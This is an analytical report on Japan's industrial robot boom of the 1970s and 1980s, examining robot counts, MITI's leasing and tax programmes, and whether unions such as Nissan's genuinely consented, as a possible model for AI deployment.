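# Japan's industrial robot policy and labour agreements of the 1970s and 1980s as a model for AI deployment

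## What was Japan's robot boom, and how were its factories run?

Japan's robot boom was the rapid spread of industrial robots through its factories between the late 1960s and about 1990. An industrial robot is a programmable machine arm that does production work, such as welding car bodies or assembling electrical goods. The first ones arrived from the United States in 1967. By 1984 Japanese factories had about twice as many robots in use as the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Sweden combined, and Japanese unions had put up little open resistance. Japan is therefore an obvious case to study for anyone planning AI deployment, meaning the use of general-purpose AI models and agents across many occupations at once.

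### From one imported machine to tens of thousands

Japan's robot boom began with an American playback robot, which was shown publicly in Japan in 1967. A playback robot records a sequence of movements once and then repeats it, and it became the usual type for welding car bodies. Several Japanese firms soon began building robots, some from their own designs and some under foreign licences, according to *50年のあゆみ* ("Fifty Years"), a history by the industry's trade body, the Japan Robot Association. Kawasaki Heavy Industries signed a licence with the American robot maker Unimation in October 1968 and completed the first Japanese-made Unimate in 1969.

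The Unimate cost 12 million yen when a new university graduate earned about 30,000 yen a month, according to Kawasaki Robotics' *50th Anniversary*. One machine therefore cost as much as 33 years of a graduate's starting pay. Kawasaki, which sold the robots, claims that each one did the work of ten experienced welders, or of twenty people over a day and a night shift. If that is right, the machine would have paid for itself in under two years, since twenty people on graduate starting pay cost 7.2 million yen a year. Japan's car makers were struggling to find welders, and they bought robots before other industries did.

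But sales were slow. Hasegawa (1974), in *Analysis and Classification of Industrial Robot Characteristics*, counted about 1,500 robots on Japanese production lines and more than fifty firms making them, or about thirty robots per maker. In those early years the makers used most of the robots in their own plants, according to GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), a set of case studies by the audit office of the US Congress. Then the 1973 oil crisis made manufacturers cut investment, and the rush of new firms into the robot business stopped.

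Robot output began to climb steeply in 1976. GAO attributed the growth to higher oil prices and employers' expectation of a labour shortage. Robots had also become cheaper relative to labour. In 1970 an average playback robot cost about twelve times an employer's annual spending on one worker. By 1978 it cost less than four times as much, because labour costs had tripled while the robot's price had hardly changed. Kawasaki took nine years to sell its first 500 Unimates and two years to sell the next 500, passing 1,000 in May 1980. The Japan Industrial Robot Association (JIRA), as the trade body was then called, at first forecast shipments of 43 billion yen for 1980, but they reached 78.4 billion. The industry remembers 1980 as the "first year of diffusion".

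Other countries used robots before Japan did, and for some years Japan was not the most intensive user. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani 1987), a study for an Austrian research institute, gives the United States 1,200 robots in 1974 and Japan 1,000. Sweden had more robots per factory worker than Japan until 1980. By 1985 Japan had 7.5 robots for every thousand manufacturing workers, against 1.2 in West Germany and 1.0 in the United States. Tani fitted a single trend to six large countries, with robots per worker growing by about 47% a year in each and only the timing differing. The United States came out 4.3 years behind Japan and Britain 7.5 years behind. The fit is close, but the method assumes that all six countries grew at the same rate, and American growth slowed in the late 1970s. On this reading, Japan led because its robot use took off earlier, while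 growing no faster than in other countries.

The boom ended with the collapse of Japan's bubble economy in the early 1990s. Orders at home shrank, manufacturers moved plants abroad, and robot makers came to depend on exports, which made up 77% of their shipments by value in 2021. In 2009, after the world financial crisis, the value of the industry's output was lower than in 1985. Junji Tsuda, a former head of the association, writes in its history that Japan had more than 30% of the world's working robots before that crisis, and that afterwards it was the only country outside southern Europe where the number in use was falling. Japan now has 446 robots per 10,000 employees, fourth in the world behind South Korea, Singapore and Germany, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas IFR reports*.

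### Who bought the robots, and for what work

Makers of electrical machinery bought 36% of the robots sold in Japan in 1980, and the car industry bought 30%, according to GAO figures. Plastics moulding followed with 10%, metalworking with 5% and metalworking machinery with 4%.

Car makers bought robots mainly to weld, and after that to paint. *Lifetime employment in Japan*, by the labour economist Koshiro, and a note printed with it describe one car company under the name X Motor Co. The company installed its first robots in 1971 and had 730 by 1981, 90% of which did welding in the body shops. It bought them largely for heavy, hazardous and monotonous work that few people would take while the economy was booming. It also wanted machines that could handle several car models on the same line, which older automatic welders could not do without new attachments.

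Tani estimates that assembly accounted for more than 80% of the robots shipped to electrical firms between 1982 and 1985, while welding accounted for about two-thirds of those shipped to car makers. Assembly robots made up about 40% of all Japanese robots shipped in those years, but only about a tenth or less of the robots in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and Spain, where the typical robot was a welding robot in a car plant. Car makers' share of the robots installed in Japan since 1978 fell from 37% that year to 24% in 1985, while plastics firms' share rose from 5% to 17% and electrical firms' share stayed at about a third. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, found the same pattern in shipment records from 1978 to 2017, with welding robots going to transport machinery makers and assembly robots to electrical firms.

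The usual explanation, that robots took over dirty and dangerous jobs nobody wanted, fits car body shops better than electrical plants. Assembling small parts is dull, but it is not clear that employers were unable to find people to do it.

### How many robots were there?

JIRA compiled the Japanese statistics, and it defined a robot more broadly than almost anyone else. It counted six classes of machine:

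- manual manipulators, which a human operator works directly
- fixed-sequence machines, which repeat set steps that are hard to change
- variable-sequence machines, which repeat set steps that are easy to change
- playback robots
- numerically controlled robots, which follow coded instructions from tapes, cards or switches
- intelligent robots, which sense their surroundings and adjust to them

Other countries usually classed manual manipulators and fixed-sequence machines as ordinary automatic equipment, not robots. Today's international standard, which the International Federation of Robotics uses, would also exclude them because it requires a robot to be an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes of movement.

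The choice makes a very large difference to the number.

| What the figure covers | Period | Machines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots made in Japan | 1968–1981 | about 76,700 | GAO |
| Robots in use, without manual and fixed-sequence machines | 1981 | 21,000 | Tani |
| Robots in use, without manual and fixed-sequence machines | 1985 | 93,000 | Tani |
| Playback, numerically controlled and intelligent robots shipped within Japan | 1978–1985 | 65,513 | Tani |

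One of the two totals for 1981 adds up all the machines ever made, and the other estimates how many were still in use. But only about 3% of output by value was exported, and most of the machines were only a few years old, so exports and scrapping cannot explain a gap of more than 55,000. Most of the gap must be simple machines that an American or German statistician would not have called robots.

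Estimates of Japan's share of the world's robots differed as well. GAO wrote in 1982 that Japan "reportedly" had about half. *History and future outlook for robots in Japan* (1984), by Yonemoto of JIRA, also put the share at approximately 50%. Tani's table for 1984 lists 67,300 robots in Japan and 31,868 in the seven other countries it covers, which puts Japan at 68% of the eight-country total.

About two-thirds is the better estimate of Japan's share of robots in the market economies in the mid-1980s, and half is a cautious estimate of its share worldwide. JIRA's broad definition of a robot doesn't explain the lower figure, because counting simple machines raises Japan's share. Japan had 76,700 machines in 1981 and Tani's other seven countries had about 10,400, which puts Japan's share at 88%. A share as low as half requires a stricter count of Japanese machines, a longer list of countries,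 or both. Among Japan, the United States, Britain and West Germany in 1985, Japan's share was 75% with variable-sequence machines and 67% without them. Tani's eight countries held more than 90% of the robots in the OECD, the club of rich market economies, but did not include the Soviet bloc.

### The institutions behind the factory gate

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran Japan's industrial policy. It preferred to deal with each industry through a single association, and it encouraged companies to form one once a new industry began to grow. Thirty-five companies founded the robot industry's association in 1971 as a discussion group, and it became the Japan Industrial Robot Association (JIRA) the next year. Both robot makers and users could join, and by the early 1980s JIRA represented about a third of the country's robot manufacturers.

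Under lifetime employment, large Japanese firms hired people straight from school and kept them until retirement. Koshiro calls it a "gentlemen's agreement" under which the employer would avoid layoffs if it could, even in a slump, and the worker would not leave. No statute or collective agreement guaranteed it, although the courts limited an employer's right to dismiss people because business was bad. Large firms loosened the practice after 1973.

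This protection covered only regular workers, whom the firm hired to stay. Non-regular workers, who might be temporary, seasonal, part-time or agency staff, did similar jobs without it. Fast-growing companies of the 1960s took on temporary workers when they could not recruit enough school-leavers. Some of these workers, most of them from the countryside, became regular employees if they performed well, but started on lower pay because they had fewer years of service.

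An enterprise union organises the regular workers of one company, whatever their trade. A welder transferred to the paint shop stays in the same union, and the union's fortunes depend on the company's. Some of these unions formed after employers had defeated more militant ones, as Nissan did in the 1953 strike.

Joint consultation meant regular meetings, separate from wage bargaining, in which management told the union its plans and asked for its views. A plan to install robots could come up there long before the two sides negotiated pay, but consultation did not commit the company to accept the union's views.

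### What "model" would have to mean

Calling this a model means claiming that somebody arranged it and that others could copy the arrangement. The claim has four parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

One possible part of the model is public money. The government backed robot leasing and gave tax relief from 1980, but this spending counts only if it changed which firms bought robots or when they bought them. Another is a written promise, such as an employer's guarantee that new technology would not lead to dismissals, provided a union could hold the company to the wording. Lifetime employment does not qualify because it was unwritten.

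Retraining is harder to establish. A company can truthfully report that it has dismissed nobody while shrinking its workforce by attrition, leaving posts empty when people retire or resign. Retraining was part of the model only if the workers whose tasks went to robots learned other work and stayed in it.

The last part is social consent, which means that the people affected by a change know its terms, have some power to refuse it, and accept it. The absence of strikes is weak evidence of consent, since workers may stay quiet either because the terms are good or because they have no way to get better ones.

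## Did the government lead the adoption of robots?

The government mostly did not lead the adoption of robots. Japanese manufacturers had been buying them for more than ten years before it offered any regular help, and the programmes that began in April 1980 were small compared with the market. They were aimed at small and medium-sized firms, which had the most trouble finding both workers and money. The large car and electrical companies that adopted robots first could manage without the programmes.

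### Two laws for the machinery industry

In 1971 Japan passed a law, usually called the Kidenho, to promote certain electronic and machinery industries. It combined two older laws because the government wanted machine builders to use more electronics. The law let MITI support chosen products with grants, tax relief and cheap loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank. MITI could also exempt companies from antitrust rules, which it hoped would lead to mergers.

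Little of this help went to robots, although they were eligible for it. GAO found only one robot research project from those years, which aimed to develop technology for an unmanned factory. The government abandoned it in the early 1970s as too ambitious.

A second temporary law, the Kijoho, took over in 1978 and was due to expire in 1985. It added software to the industries covered. According to *Japanese Industrial Policy* (1983), Yendelowitz's testimony to the US Congress on GAO's behalf, it favoured joint projects over mergers because MITI had failed to bring about most of the mergers it wanted. Paul Aron, an analyst at the brokerage Daiwa Securities America, dates the robot's official recognition to this law. In a paper printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), he writes that the law classed robots as a product whose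 research deserved support and that would make other industries more efficient. The listing itself provided no funding, and money for robot buyers came two years later.

### A scheme borrowed from computers

MITI had already used leasing to help the young computer industry. IBM rented its computers to customers, and Japanese makers struggled to do the same because a maker that rents out a machine pays to build it at once but recovers the money over several years. The makers asked MITI for help, and MITI suggested a leasing company owned jointly by industry and the state. According to GAO, both the makers and the Ministry of Finance objected to the state holding shares, and the compromise was loans from the Japan Development Bank.

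The Japan Electronic Computer Company opened in August 1961. When a customer applied, the company bought the computer from the maker and rented it out, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020). After the first year, the customer could return the machine at three months' notice, and the maker had to take it back at its remaining book value. The museum states that the government held half the capital, but GAO's account is more convincing because it describes the argument over a state shareholding and how it ended.

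The leasing scheme worked well enough for some makers to outgrow it. Hitachi, which had set up its own leasing programme, refused to contribute when the leasing company asked its shareholders for more capital in 1976. Fujitsu overtook IBM in Japanese computer sales in 1979. But the computer makers also had import quotas, high tariffs and a government order to buy Japanese, so leasing alone does not explain their success.

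Computers also received far more public money than robots. In fiscal 1980 the Development Bank lent just under 48 billion yen to the computer leasing company and 420 million yen, less than a hundredth as much, to the new robot leasing company.

### The Japan Robot Leasing Company

The Japan Robot Leasing Company (JAROL) opened in April 1980. Twenty-four robot makers owned 70% of it and ten insurance companies owned 30%, and together they paid in 100 million yen. Seven general leasing companies joined by December and added 14 million yen. The government bought no shares but helped through low-interest loans from the Development Bank, which supplied about 60% of JAROL's operating funds. Commercial lenders supplied the rest.

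JAROL had to repay those loans, so the subsidy was only the difference between the state bank's interest rate and the market rate. Assuming a difference of two percentage points, the subsidy on 420 million yen would have been 8.4 million yen a year, less than the price of a single playback robot, which was about 11 million yen.

Many robot makers did not want to take part. GAO does not record why, but some were large, diversified companies that may have thought, as Hitachi did about computers, that they could finance their own sales. Government and industry argued for roughly a year before the company opened, and a representative of one maker told GAO that the makers felt they had to join because the government was behind it. This is the best evidence that MITI led, because it had no legal power to make them join and still got two dozen companies to put money into a scheme that many of them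 disliked.

Robot makers did benefit from JAROL. It bought outright each robot it leased, so the maker was paid at once while the customer paid in instalments. It also leased only machines made by its member companies, which gave them a sales channel that other makers lacked.

JAROL appealed to small firms because it gave them credit. Japanese officials told GAO that private leasing companies often did not want small customers. Bankruptcies were running at about 1,500 a month in the early 1980s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese workers struggle to control the robot revolution*, so their reluctance is understandable. JAROL could offer better terms because it did not aim to make a profit and could borrow cheaply from the Development Bank. The bank charged a lower rate and handed over the whole loan, whereas a city bank might keep back 10% to 20% as a deposit. A borrower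 who pays 8% on a loan but can use only four-fifths of it is effectively paying 10%.

Robots could also take more than a year to save money. Aron describes a Japanese company that expected its robots to pay for themselves within twelve months. Instead, production fell and total costs rose by 30%. By the end of the second year, costs were 25% lower than they would have been with manual production. A large company could wait for those savings, but a small one repaying a bank loan might have failed first.

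JAROL signed 52 leases in its first full year, worth 1.143 billion yen. It had expected 500 million according to GAO, or planned for 700 million according to Aron. MITI officials estimated that small and medium-sized firms accounted for 90% of the leases, or about 47. Their demand was probably much larger, since the Monitor reported that 40% of 600 smaller firms surveyed in Tokyo, or about 240, planned to switch from human to robot labour.

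The first leases were "full payout" contracts, meaning that the payments covered the whole price of the machine. A customer whose robot went out of date after three years had to keep paying. From April 1981 JAROL also rented robots for two or three years, planning to rent them again to the same firm or another. This moved the risk of obsolescence from the customer to JAROL.

### One lease in numbers

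The average lease was for 21.9 million yen over 60 to 63 months, or 4.2 to 4.4 million yen a year before interest. Aron gives a longer average term of six and a half years, which would lower the annual payment to 3.4 million yen.

Shinichi Matsuda, JAROL's president, told the Monitor in 1983 that a skilled worker cost a firm 5 million yen a year and worked only eight hours a day, while a manager could get a robot that worked round the clock for about twice as much. If he meant the purchase price, the average lease covered about two robots, or one robot and its surrounding equipment.

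A year's lease payments thus came to a little less than one skilled worker's annual cost. But if 21.9 million was the price of the equipment alone and the customer paid 8% interest on it (also an assumed rate), the yearly payment over five years would be about 5.3 million. A firm that replaced one worker on one shift would then lose a little money, while replacing one worker on each of two shifts would save it nearly 5 million a year.

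Matsuda was selling leases, and his comparison overstated the saving from using a robot. Someone still had to program it, repair it and load parts into it. The Monitor reported that small firms that had switched to robots used a few part-timers, mainly housewives, to feed the machines. Their wages and the cost of installing the robot have to be subtracted from the saving. In *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, written for the US International Trade Commission, Hogge and Cutchin (1983) found that installation in the United States added between 175% and 500% of the robot's price.

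### Tax relief, safety loans and research

A company usually deducts the price of a machine from its taxable profit gradually over the machine's life, which is called depreciation. From April 1980 to March 1983, Japan let manufacturers that installed computerised robots deduct an extra share of the price in the first year, on top of normal depreciation. This extra deduction was 13% of the price in the first two years of the plan and 10% in the third. According to one estimate that GAO cites, a firm that combined every available allowance could deduct as much as 52.5% of the price in the first year, but the robot allowance supplied only 13 percentage points of that.

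The allowance let a company delay tax but didn't change the total it could deduct over the robot's life. On a playback robot costing 11 million yen, the extra deduction was 1.43 million yen, which deferred 572,000 yen of tax at an assumed rate of 40%. If the company paid that tax four years later on average, and its cost of capital was 8% a year, the delay was worth about 150,000 yen, or 1.4% of the robot's price. A company with no taxable profit in the year of the extra deduction got no immediate benefit.

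The low-interest safety loans had a larger budget, 5.8 billion yen for fiscal 1980, or about five times the value of JAROL's leases. Two public lenders, the Small Business Finance Corporation and the People's Finance Corporation, offered them to small and medium-sized firms that wanted robots for dirty or dangerous work. The loans ran for ten years, with no repayment due in the first two. JIRA helped decide which machines qualified. Officials who spoke to GAO called JAROL the government's most widely used measure, which suggests that the lenders may not have lent the full amount. Firms could also borrow for robots from an existing modernisation fund, which central and regional governments financed equally.

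Government research money went mainly to one project, budgeted at about 13 billion yen between 1977 and 1983, to develop production systems that could make small batches of many different metal parts. A seven-year, 30-billion-yen national programme to build more advanced robots was due to begin in April 1982, but the government postponed it for lack of money. By June 1983 Yendelowitz expected it to go ahead with about $70 million, a little over half the original sum.

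Private companies paid for most robot research. Aron told Congress that they were the "overwhelming source" of its funding. A JIRA survey in 1979 found that more than two-thirds of 107 robot makers did their own research. In 1980, 85 university and government institutes worked on industrial robots with a combined budget of 322 million yen, not counting salaries.

### Was the boom "state-led"?

The sums look modest beside the 78.4 billion yen of robots that Japanese makers shipped in 1980.

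| Measure | Sum in billion yen | Compared with 1980 robot shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Development Bank loans to JAROL, fiscal 1980 | 0.42 | 0.5% |
| JAROL leases, first full year | 1.143 | 1.5% |
| Safety loans, fiscal 1980 budget | 5.8 | 7.4% |
| Flexible production research, average per year | 1.9 | 2.4% |

The periods do not match exactly, because Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March. The denominator of the 1.5% figure also includes many simple machines. In Aron's breakdown for 1980, playback, numerically controlled and intelligent robots account for only 20.7 billion yen. If every JAROL lease was for one of these advanced robots, leasing financed about 5.5% of them, which is still a small part of the market.

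The timing is also evidence against the view that the government led adoption. Robot output began to rise steeply in 1976, four years before the government's programmes opened, and Kawasaki sold its thousandth Unimate a month after JAROL was founded. GAO found that the industry had developed "with little or no government assistance" until the late 1970s, and Yendelowitz told Congress that government involvement had "trailed industry development". Some of the Japanese industry representatives GAO interviewed thought the state had helped by creating demand and removing dirty and dangerous jobs from small firms, but they accepted that the robot industry would have kept growing without government help.

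Other American officials saw more government help. *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, a 1991 US government study, reports that the Japanese and Western European industries received "substantial government assistance". Hogge and Cutchin found that the US government gave robot makers almost no direct research money, so Japanese support may have looked substantial by comparison. But the US Defense Department spent about $27 million in 1982 on sensors and artificial intelligence that robot makers could draw on, while Japan's flexible production project cost less than $8 million a year at the exchange rate of the time.

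MITI officials rejected the charge that their help was unnecessary. They told GAO that it was too early to measure results because the programmes had started only in April 1980. They argued that small firms could not or would not buy robots by themselves, although the worker shortage hurt them most, and that private companies were too short-sighted to pay for long-range research. One analyst replied that robot makers were all large, diversified companies that could pay for their own research. In fact, 41% of the makers had less than 100 million yen of capital. The analyst's claim is more accurate for the biggest makers, such as Fujitsu Fanuc, which could draw on a parent company's money.

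Coordination through JIRA is harder to value. JIRA was a government corporation for its first year, then became a private association with MITI's agreement. It surveyed markets at home and abroad, followed new technology and worked on new uses for robots. Hogge and Cutchin report that its members could also get interest-free loans to test robots on the market and translate foreign documents. A small maker could not easily have done this work alone. Yendelowitz described a side effect that is also impossible to quantify. Commercial lenders treated firms with government research support as good credit risks, so a small amount of public money may have brought in a larger amount of private lending.

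Leasing had helped Japanese computer makers compete with IBM, which gave MITI a precedent for leasing robots. But the robot makers had no dominant foreign rival in their home market, and by 1980 they were already selling far more than they had forecast. It was the buyers who had trouble with financing, and JAROL's 52 leases eased that problem for a few dozen of them.

### Does tax relief make firms buy robots?

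The value of leases and loans can be compared with robot sales, but the same comparison doesn't work for the depreciation allowance, because any manufacturer could claim it and many claimants would have bought a robot anyway. A later Japanese tax break gives some idea of how firms respond to such incentives.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, studied a tax scheme for equipment purchases that ran from January 2014 to March 2017. Before 2014, only firms with no more than 100 million yen of capital and 1,000 regular employees could claim special relief on these purchases. The scheme extended relief to larger firms, which could write off the whole cost of a qualifying machine at once or take a tax credit of up to 5% for purchases up to March 2016. After that, the immediate write-off fell to half the cost. In 2017 the larger firms lost the relief, while the smaller ones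 kept a version of it.

Firms that buy robots are often already growing, so simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would confuse the effect of robots with the effect of success. The three economists avoided this problem by using the legal write-off rate, which no single firm could control. They first measured how much the rate changed robot buying, and then how much the purchases it caused changed employment and sales. They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes common to all firms in a given year.

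No existing data covered individual Japanese firms' robot purchases, so researchers surveyed 13,000 companies with at least 50 employees. They asked each company to copy its robot purchases since 2010 from its accounts, and 1,681 replied. To check whether firms that didn't reply were different, they sent reminders to a randomly chosen half of the slow responders. The reminders brought in more replies, and the extra firms had bought about as many robots as the others. Leases made up only 0.6% of the purchases, but firms were copying from registers of fixed assets, which may leave out leased machines.

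Tax relief increased robot buying. Going from no special write-off to a full one raised a firm's chance of buying robots in a given year by 2.5 percentage points. Employment rose by about 2% and sales by about 5%. In a separate analysis, employment was higher one to three years after a firm bought its first robots in the period.

The claim that the robots themselves created these jobs is weaker. Taken literally, the estimate means that a firm that bought robots because of the tax break more than doubled its workforce and increased its sales eightfold, which is hard to believe. The tax break also covered other machinery and software, so the estimate probably includes jobs that other new equipment helped to create. The finding that firms did not shrink is more reliable than the estimate of how much they grew.

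Adachi and colleagues counted all employees together, so their results cannot show whether the new jobs were regular or non-regular. Studies that separate the two have had different results. In nursing homes, where Japan's regional governments subsidised care robots, the extra staff were all non-regular, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021). The estimates for regular staff were negative but too uncertain to count as a fall. *Structural adjustment and changes to employment use in Japan*, which covers manufacturing plants from 2001 to 2014, instead links the spread of robots to fewer non-regular workers, partly because plants with robots dismissed some of them. The factory result is the closer guide to the 1980s, though it does not prove that robots caused the loss.

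South Korea did the opposite in 2018, when it cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms. Korean industries then installed 28% fewer robots than comparable Japanese ones, with no clear average effect on employment, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). ITIF is a think tank that opposes taxing robots, but its result is consistent with the Japanese evidence that firms respond to tax relief.

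These two cases allow a rough guess about 1980. The allowance was worth about 1.4% of a robot's price on the assumptions above. If firms responded as strongly as Korean ones, which cut purchases by 7% for each percentage point of credit they lost, the allowance would have raised robot purchases by about 10%. The Japanese estimates from 2014 suggest an increase closer to 2.5%. At the higher figure, the allowance accounted for about 7 billion yen of the robots shipped in 1980. Including all of JAROL's leases and the entire safety loan budget, and assuming that none of those firms would otherwise have bought a robot, brings the total to 14 billion yen, or 18% of shipments. Even on these generous assumptions, Japanese makers would have shipped more than four-fifths of their 1980 total without the leases, loans and tax relief that began that year.

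## Why did unions accept robots, and was it consent?

Most Japanese unions accepted robots because they expected their members to keep their jobs and share in the profits, and because the early machines took over work that few people wanted. This was only partly consent. At Nissan, where researchers have studied both union officers and members, the leaders could make the company accept conditions, but ordinary members had little say and good reason not to object.

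### Too few workers

A union has less to fear from a machine when the employer has vacancies it cannot fill. Deng, Fujio and colleagues (2023), in *Labor shortage and early robotization in Japan*, digitised old records of labour shortages by industry and compared them with each industry's robot adoption between 1978 and 1991. Shortages of unskilled factory workers were strongly linked to adopting more robots afterwards, while industries short of skilled workers tended to adopt fewer. Deng and colleagues suggest that skilled labour may complement automation, which would make sense if firms need skilled people to program and repair their robots.

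The result is an association across industries, so another difference between them could explain part of it. A fast-growing industry, for example, would both run short of workers and buy more machines.

Few employers gave a labour shortage as a main reason for automating. In November 1982 the Ministry of Labour asked plants that used microelectronics (ME), the Japanese name for chip-based automation, to give up to two main reasons for introducing it. Kitamura, in *ME化のもとでの労働と労働組合 (上)* ("Work and Unions under Microelectronics, Part 1"), reports that 63.2% chose saving labour, 62.5% better quality or precision, 33.2% lower costs, and only 4.6% a labour shortage. Many of these plants will have had computer-controlled machine tools in mind rather than robots.

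The survey weakens the idea that robots mostly filled vacant jobs, but it does not refute Deng and colleagues, because an employer who could not find workers and one who wanted a smaller payroll could both answer "saving labour". At some firms the labour shortage had also eased by the time robot sales took off. Nissan hired less than half its usual number of school-leavers and students in 1983, partly because fewer employees were leaving, according to Shorrock's company portrait *Nissan* in the magazine Multinational Monitor.

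Skilled workers could not count on being needed to work with robots either. In the ministry's survey, the mix of workers had changed considerably in about 16% of the production processes with microelectronic equipment. Of these processes, 60% had fewer skilled workers than before and 14% had more, while 59% had more engineers.

### Heavy and dangerous work

Hatsuo Sato started as a welder at Nissan's Zama plant in the 1960s, stretching and crouching to reach his welding points as car frames moved past. By 1982 he was a foreman with 12 men and 18 robots, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At Nissan Motors, a robot is more than just a number*. He said that each robot did the work of one and a half men, or 27 men for the whole line, but that because the plant kept growing, nobody had lost a job. Nissan had trained him and his colleagues for three months, and he found the new work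 more interesting.

Sato's account is good evidence of what welders escaped, but weaker evidence of how the rest of the workforce felt, because he had been promoted and worked in a plant that Nissan liked to show to foreign leaders. In the ministry's survey, only 4.1% of plants gave a better working environment as a main reason for buying robots. Relief from bad jobs still made robots easier to accept, whatever the employer's motive.

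### Steady jobs and a share of the profits

Regular workers in large companies counted on lifetime employment, and the ministry's survey suggests they were right to. Only 0.4% of plants with ME equipment had dismissed people or asked for voluntary redundancies because of it. Sato expected to stay at Nissan until he retired at 60.

He also had a direct interest in the company's profits. He earned 300,000 yen a month plus a yearly bonus of 1.4 million yen, which made up 28% of his annual pay. A worker paid this way gains when a machine raises the company's profits, if he still works there and the company shares some of the profit with him. The law guaranteed neither condition, and unions had argued about both since the 1950s.

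### The productivity bargain of 1955

The Japan Productivity Center opened in March 1955 to promote higher productivity, with business leaders, academics and some unions taking part. The Japan Productivity Center's *生産性運動に関する３原則* ("Three Principles of the Productivity Movement") sets out what workers could expect in return:

- **Employment.** Higher productivity will increase employment in the end. Where it creates surplus staff for a time, government and industry should work together to prevent unemployment, as far as possible, through transfers and other measures.
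- **Consultation.** Labour and management should study and discuss how to raise productivity, in a way that suits each company.
- **Fair sharing.** Managers, workers and consumers should share the gains fairly, in line with the state of the national economy.

*The Productivity Movement in Japan* (Taniguchi 2014), written by the then president of the centre's successor body, credits unions, management and academics with making the movement work. But the wording of the movement's principles left employers considerable discretion, because it set no minimum share of the gains for workers and no penalty for companies that dismissed people.

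Not all unions accepted the offer. Sohyo, then the largest union federation, attacked the new centre in *生産性増強運動にたいする基本的態度* (1955) ("Basic Position on the Movement to Increase Productivity") as the work of big capitalists under American guidance. It pointed out that workers had already raised labour productivity to 140% of the pre-war level by fiscal 1953, despite poor housing and dangerous workplaces. Sohyo did not object to productivity itself, but to large companies forming cartels and cutting output to keep prices up when they could have passed the gains on to the public.

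The centre needed years to overcome this distrust. *高度経済成長期における日本生産性本部の活動* ("The Japan Productivity Center's Activities in the High-Growth Period"; Shimanishi, Mori and Umezaki, 2012) analyses oral histories from the centre's staff. Employers and unions had both believed since before the war that cooperation raised productivity, but unions strongly doubted that they would get their share. The staff presented themselves as a neutral third party, set up places where the two sides could talk, and relied on survey results and study tours instead of pressing their own opinions. Because these are the recollections of people who ran the programme, they probably make persuasion look more important than it was, and some employers had used much rougher methods.

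### What 554 unions answered

By the early 1980s few unions opposed the new technology. The Japan Institute of Labor, a research body, surveyed 554 unions and published the results in March 1984. According to Klay, in *How are Japanese unions responding to microelectronics-based automation?*, 53.6% favoured microelectronics "as a rule", 36.6% called it "unavoidable" and 2% opposed it as a rule. The other 7.8% gave a different answer or none.

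A little over half the unions welcomed the technology, and more than a third were resigned to it. Those that called it unavoidable had accepted it, but may have thought they had no choice. The answers came from unions, so they do not show how many members agreed. More than half the unions had already negotiated over microelectronics (ME). The unions expected surplus labour to be the biggest problem, in offices as well as factories, which shows that many of them did not simply trust lifetime employment to protect their members.

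The federations put conditions on their acceptance. In 1985 Denki Roren, the federation of electrical machinery workers' unions, whose industry bought the most robots, told its members to oppose and block any company plans for microelectronic equipment that would directly cut staff. Domei, the largest private-sector federation, wanted companies to assess the effects on workers before any equipment arrived. Sohyo wanted to ban the use of computer data to judge individual workers unless both the worker and the union agreed. The federations also raised safety, since robots had occasionally killed people.

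These guidelines date from 1985, when car makers had been using robots for well over a decade. They were demands, and each enterprise union had to get its own company to agree to them.

### The 1953 strike at Nissan

Nissan's enterprise union came to power by defeating Zenji, the industry-wide car workers' union that Nissan's workers belonged to in the early 1950s. According to Shorrock, the workers controlled the speed of the line, overtime and working conditions, and could bring 20,000 people to a demonstration. Management set out to break Zenji, which Eguchi Yukihito, a Nissan vice-president, described to Shorrock as "bent on class struggle".

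In the 1953 wage round, Zenji asked for minimum wages that rose with skill, while employers in many industries were trying to cut costs and took a harder line than before, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *労使関係* ("Labour Relations"), an official review of that year. Nissan refused to negotiate, closed the factory and locked the workers out. It fired several hundred people, and the authorities arrested several union leaders. After 100 days the union had run out of money and gave up. Meanwhile a new union had formed with Nissan's backing and signed a contract with the company.

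Nissan maintains that the new union saved the company. Its critics blame Nissan and the American occupation authorities for destroying the old union. The charge against the occupation authorities cannot be right as it stands, because the occupation ended in April 1952, more than a year before the strike.

Most accounts of these events come from people who took part in them. Yoshida (2004), in *全自解散前後の日産の労使関係の動向* ("Labour Relations at Nissan before and after the Dissolution of Zenji"), explains that the new union kept its documents, and its federation later used them to write a solid official history. Many of the old union's papers disappeared, and its side of the story rests largely on memory. A former national officer of Zenji wrote one of the books on that side with Saga Ichiro, the sociologist who is also the new union's main critic.

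The new union, which Shioji Ichiro came to dominate, supported management almost completely. In 1954 he asked fellow workers to take deep pay cuts to help the company. Between 1955 and 1973 the union supported and often suggested new machinery, and it stopped intervening over line speed and working conditions. When Nissan introduced its first robots, older workers remembered what had happened to the last union that fought the company.

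### Did workers comply out of fear?

Saga told Shorrock that the union's leaders picked candidates for union office by loyalty, and that these candidates almost always won 100% of the votes. He said members voted while supervisors watched, and the supervisors knew when someone had voted against a candidate. Anyone who criticised the union or the company at a shop-floor meeting could expect abuse from union officers, he said, and those who persisted risked demotion, transfer or dismissal.

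The pay system also discouraged dissent. A worker's basic wage was usually less than 11% of gross pay, while a "special allowance" made up more than 65%. Supervisors and union stewards set the allowance by evaluating each worker, so a reputation for disloyalty could lower a worker's pay. Union leaders could also influence promotion. Saga described squads that watched for dissidents, and said that almost all the workers he had interviewed were afraid of the union.

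Shorrock also reports that a union at a parts plant expelled a small group of workers who had called for higher wages for women. The company then fired them. They went to court and showed that the women earned far less than the men, but the union pressed the women to withdraw their statements, and the dismissals stood.

Near-unanimous votes taken while supervisors watched are very weak evidence that workers were content, though contentment could in principle have produced them. Saga's account of the pay system explains why workers would keep quiet even if nobody threatened them.

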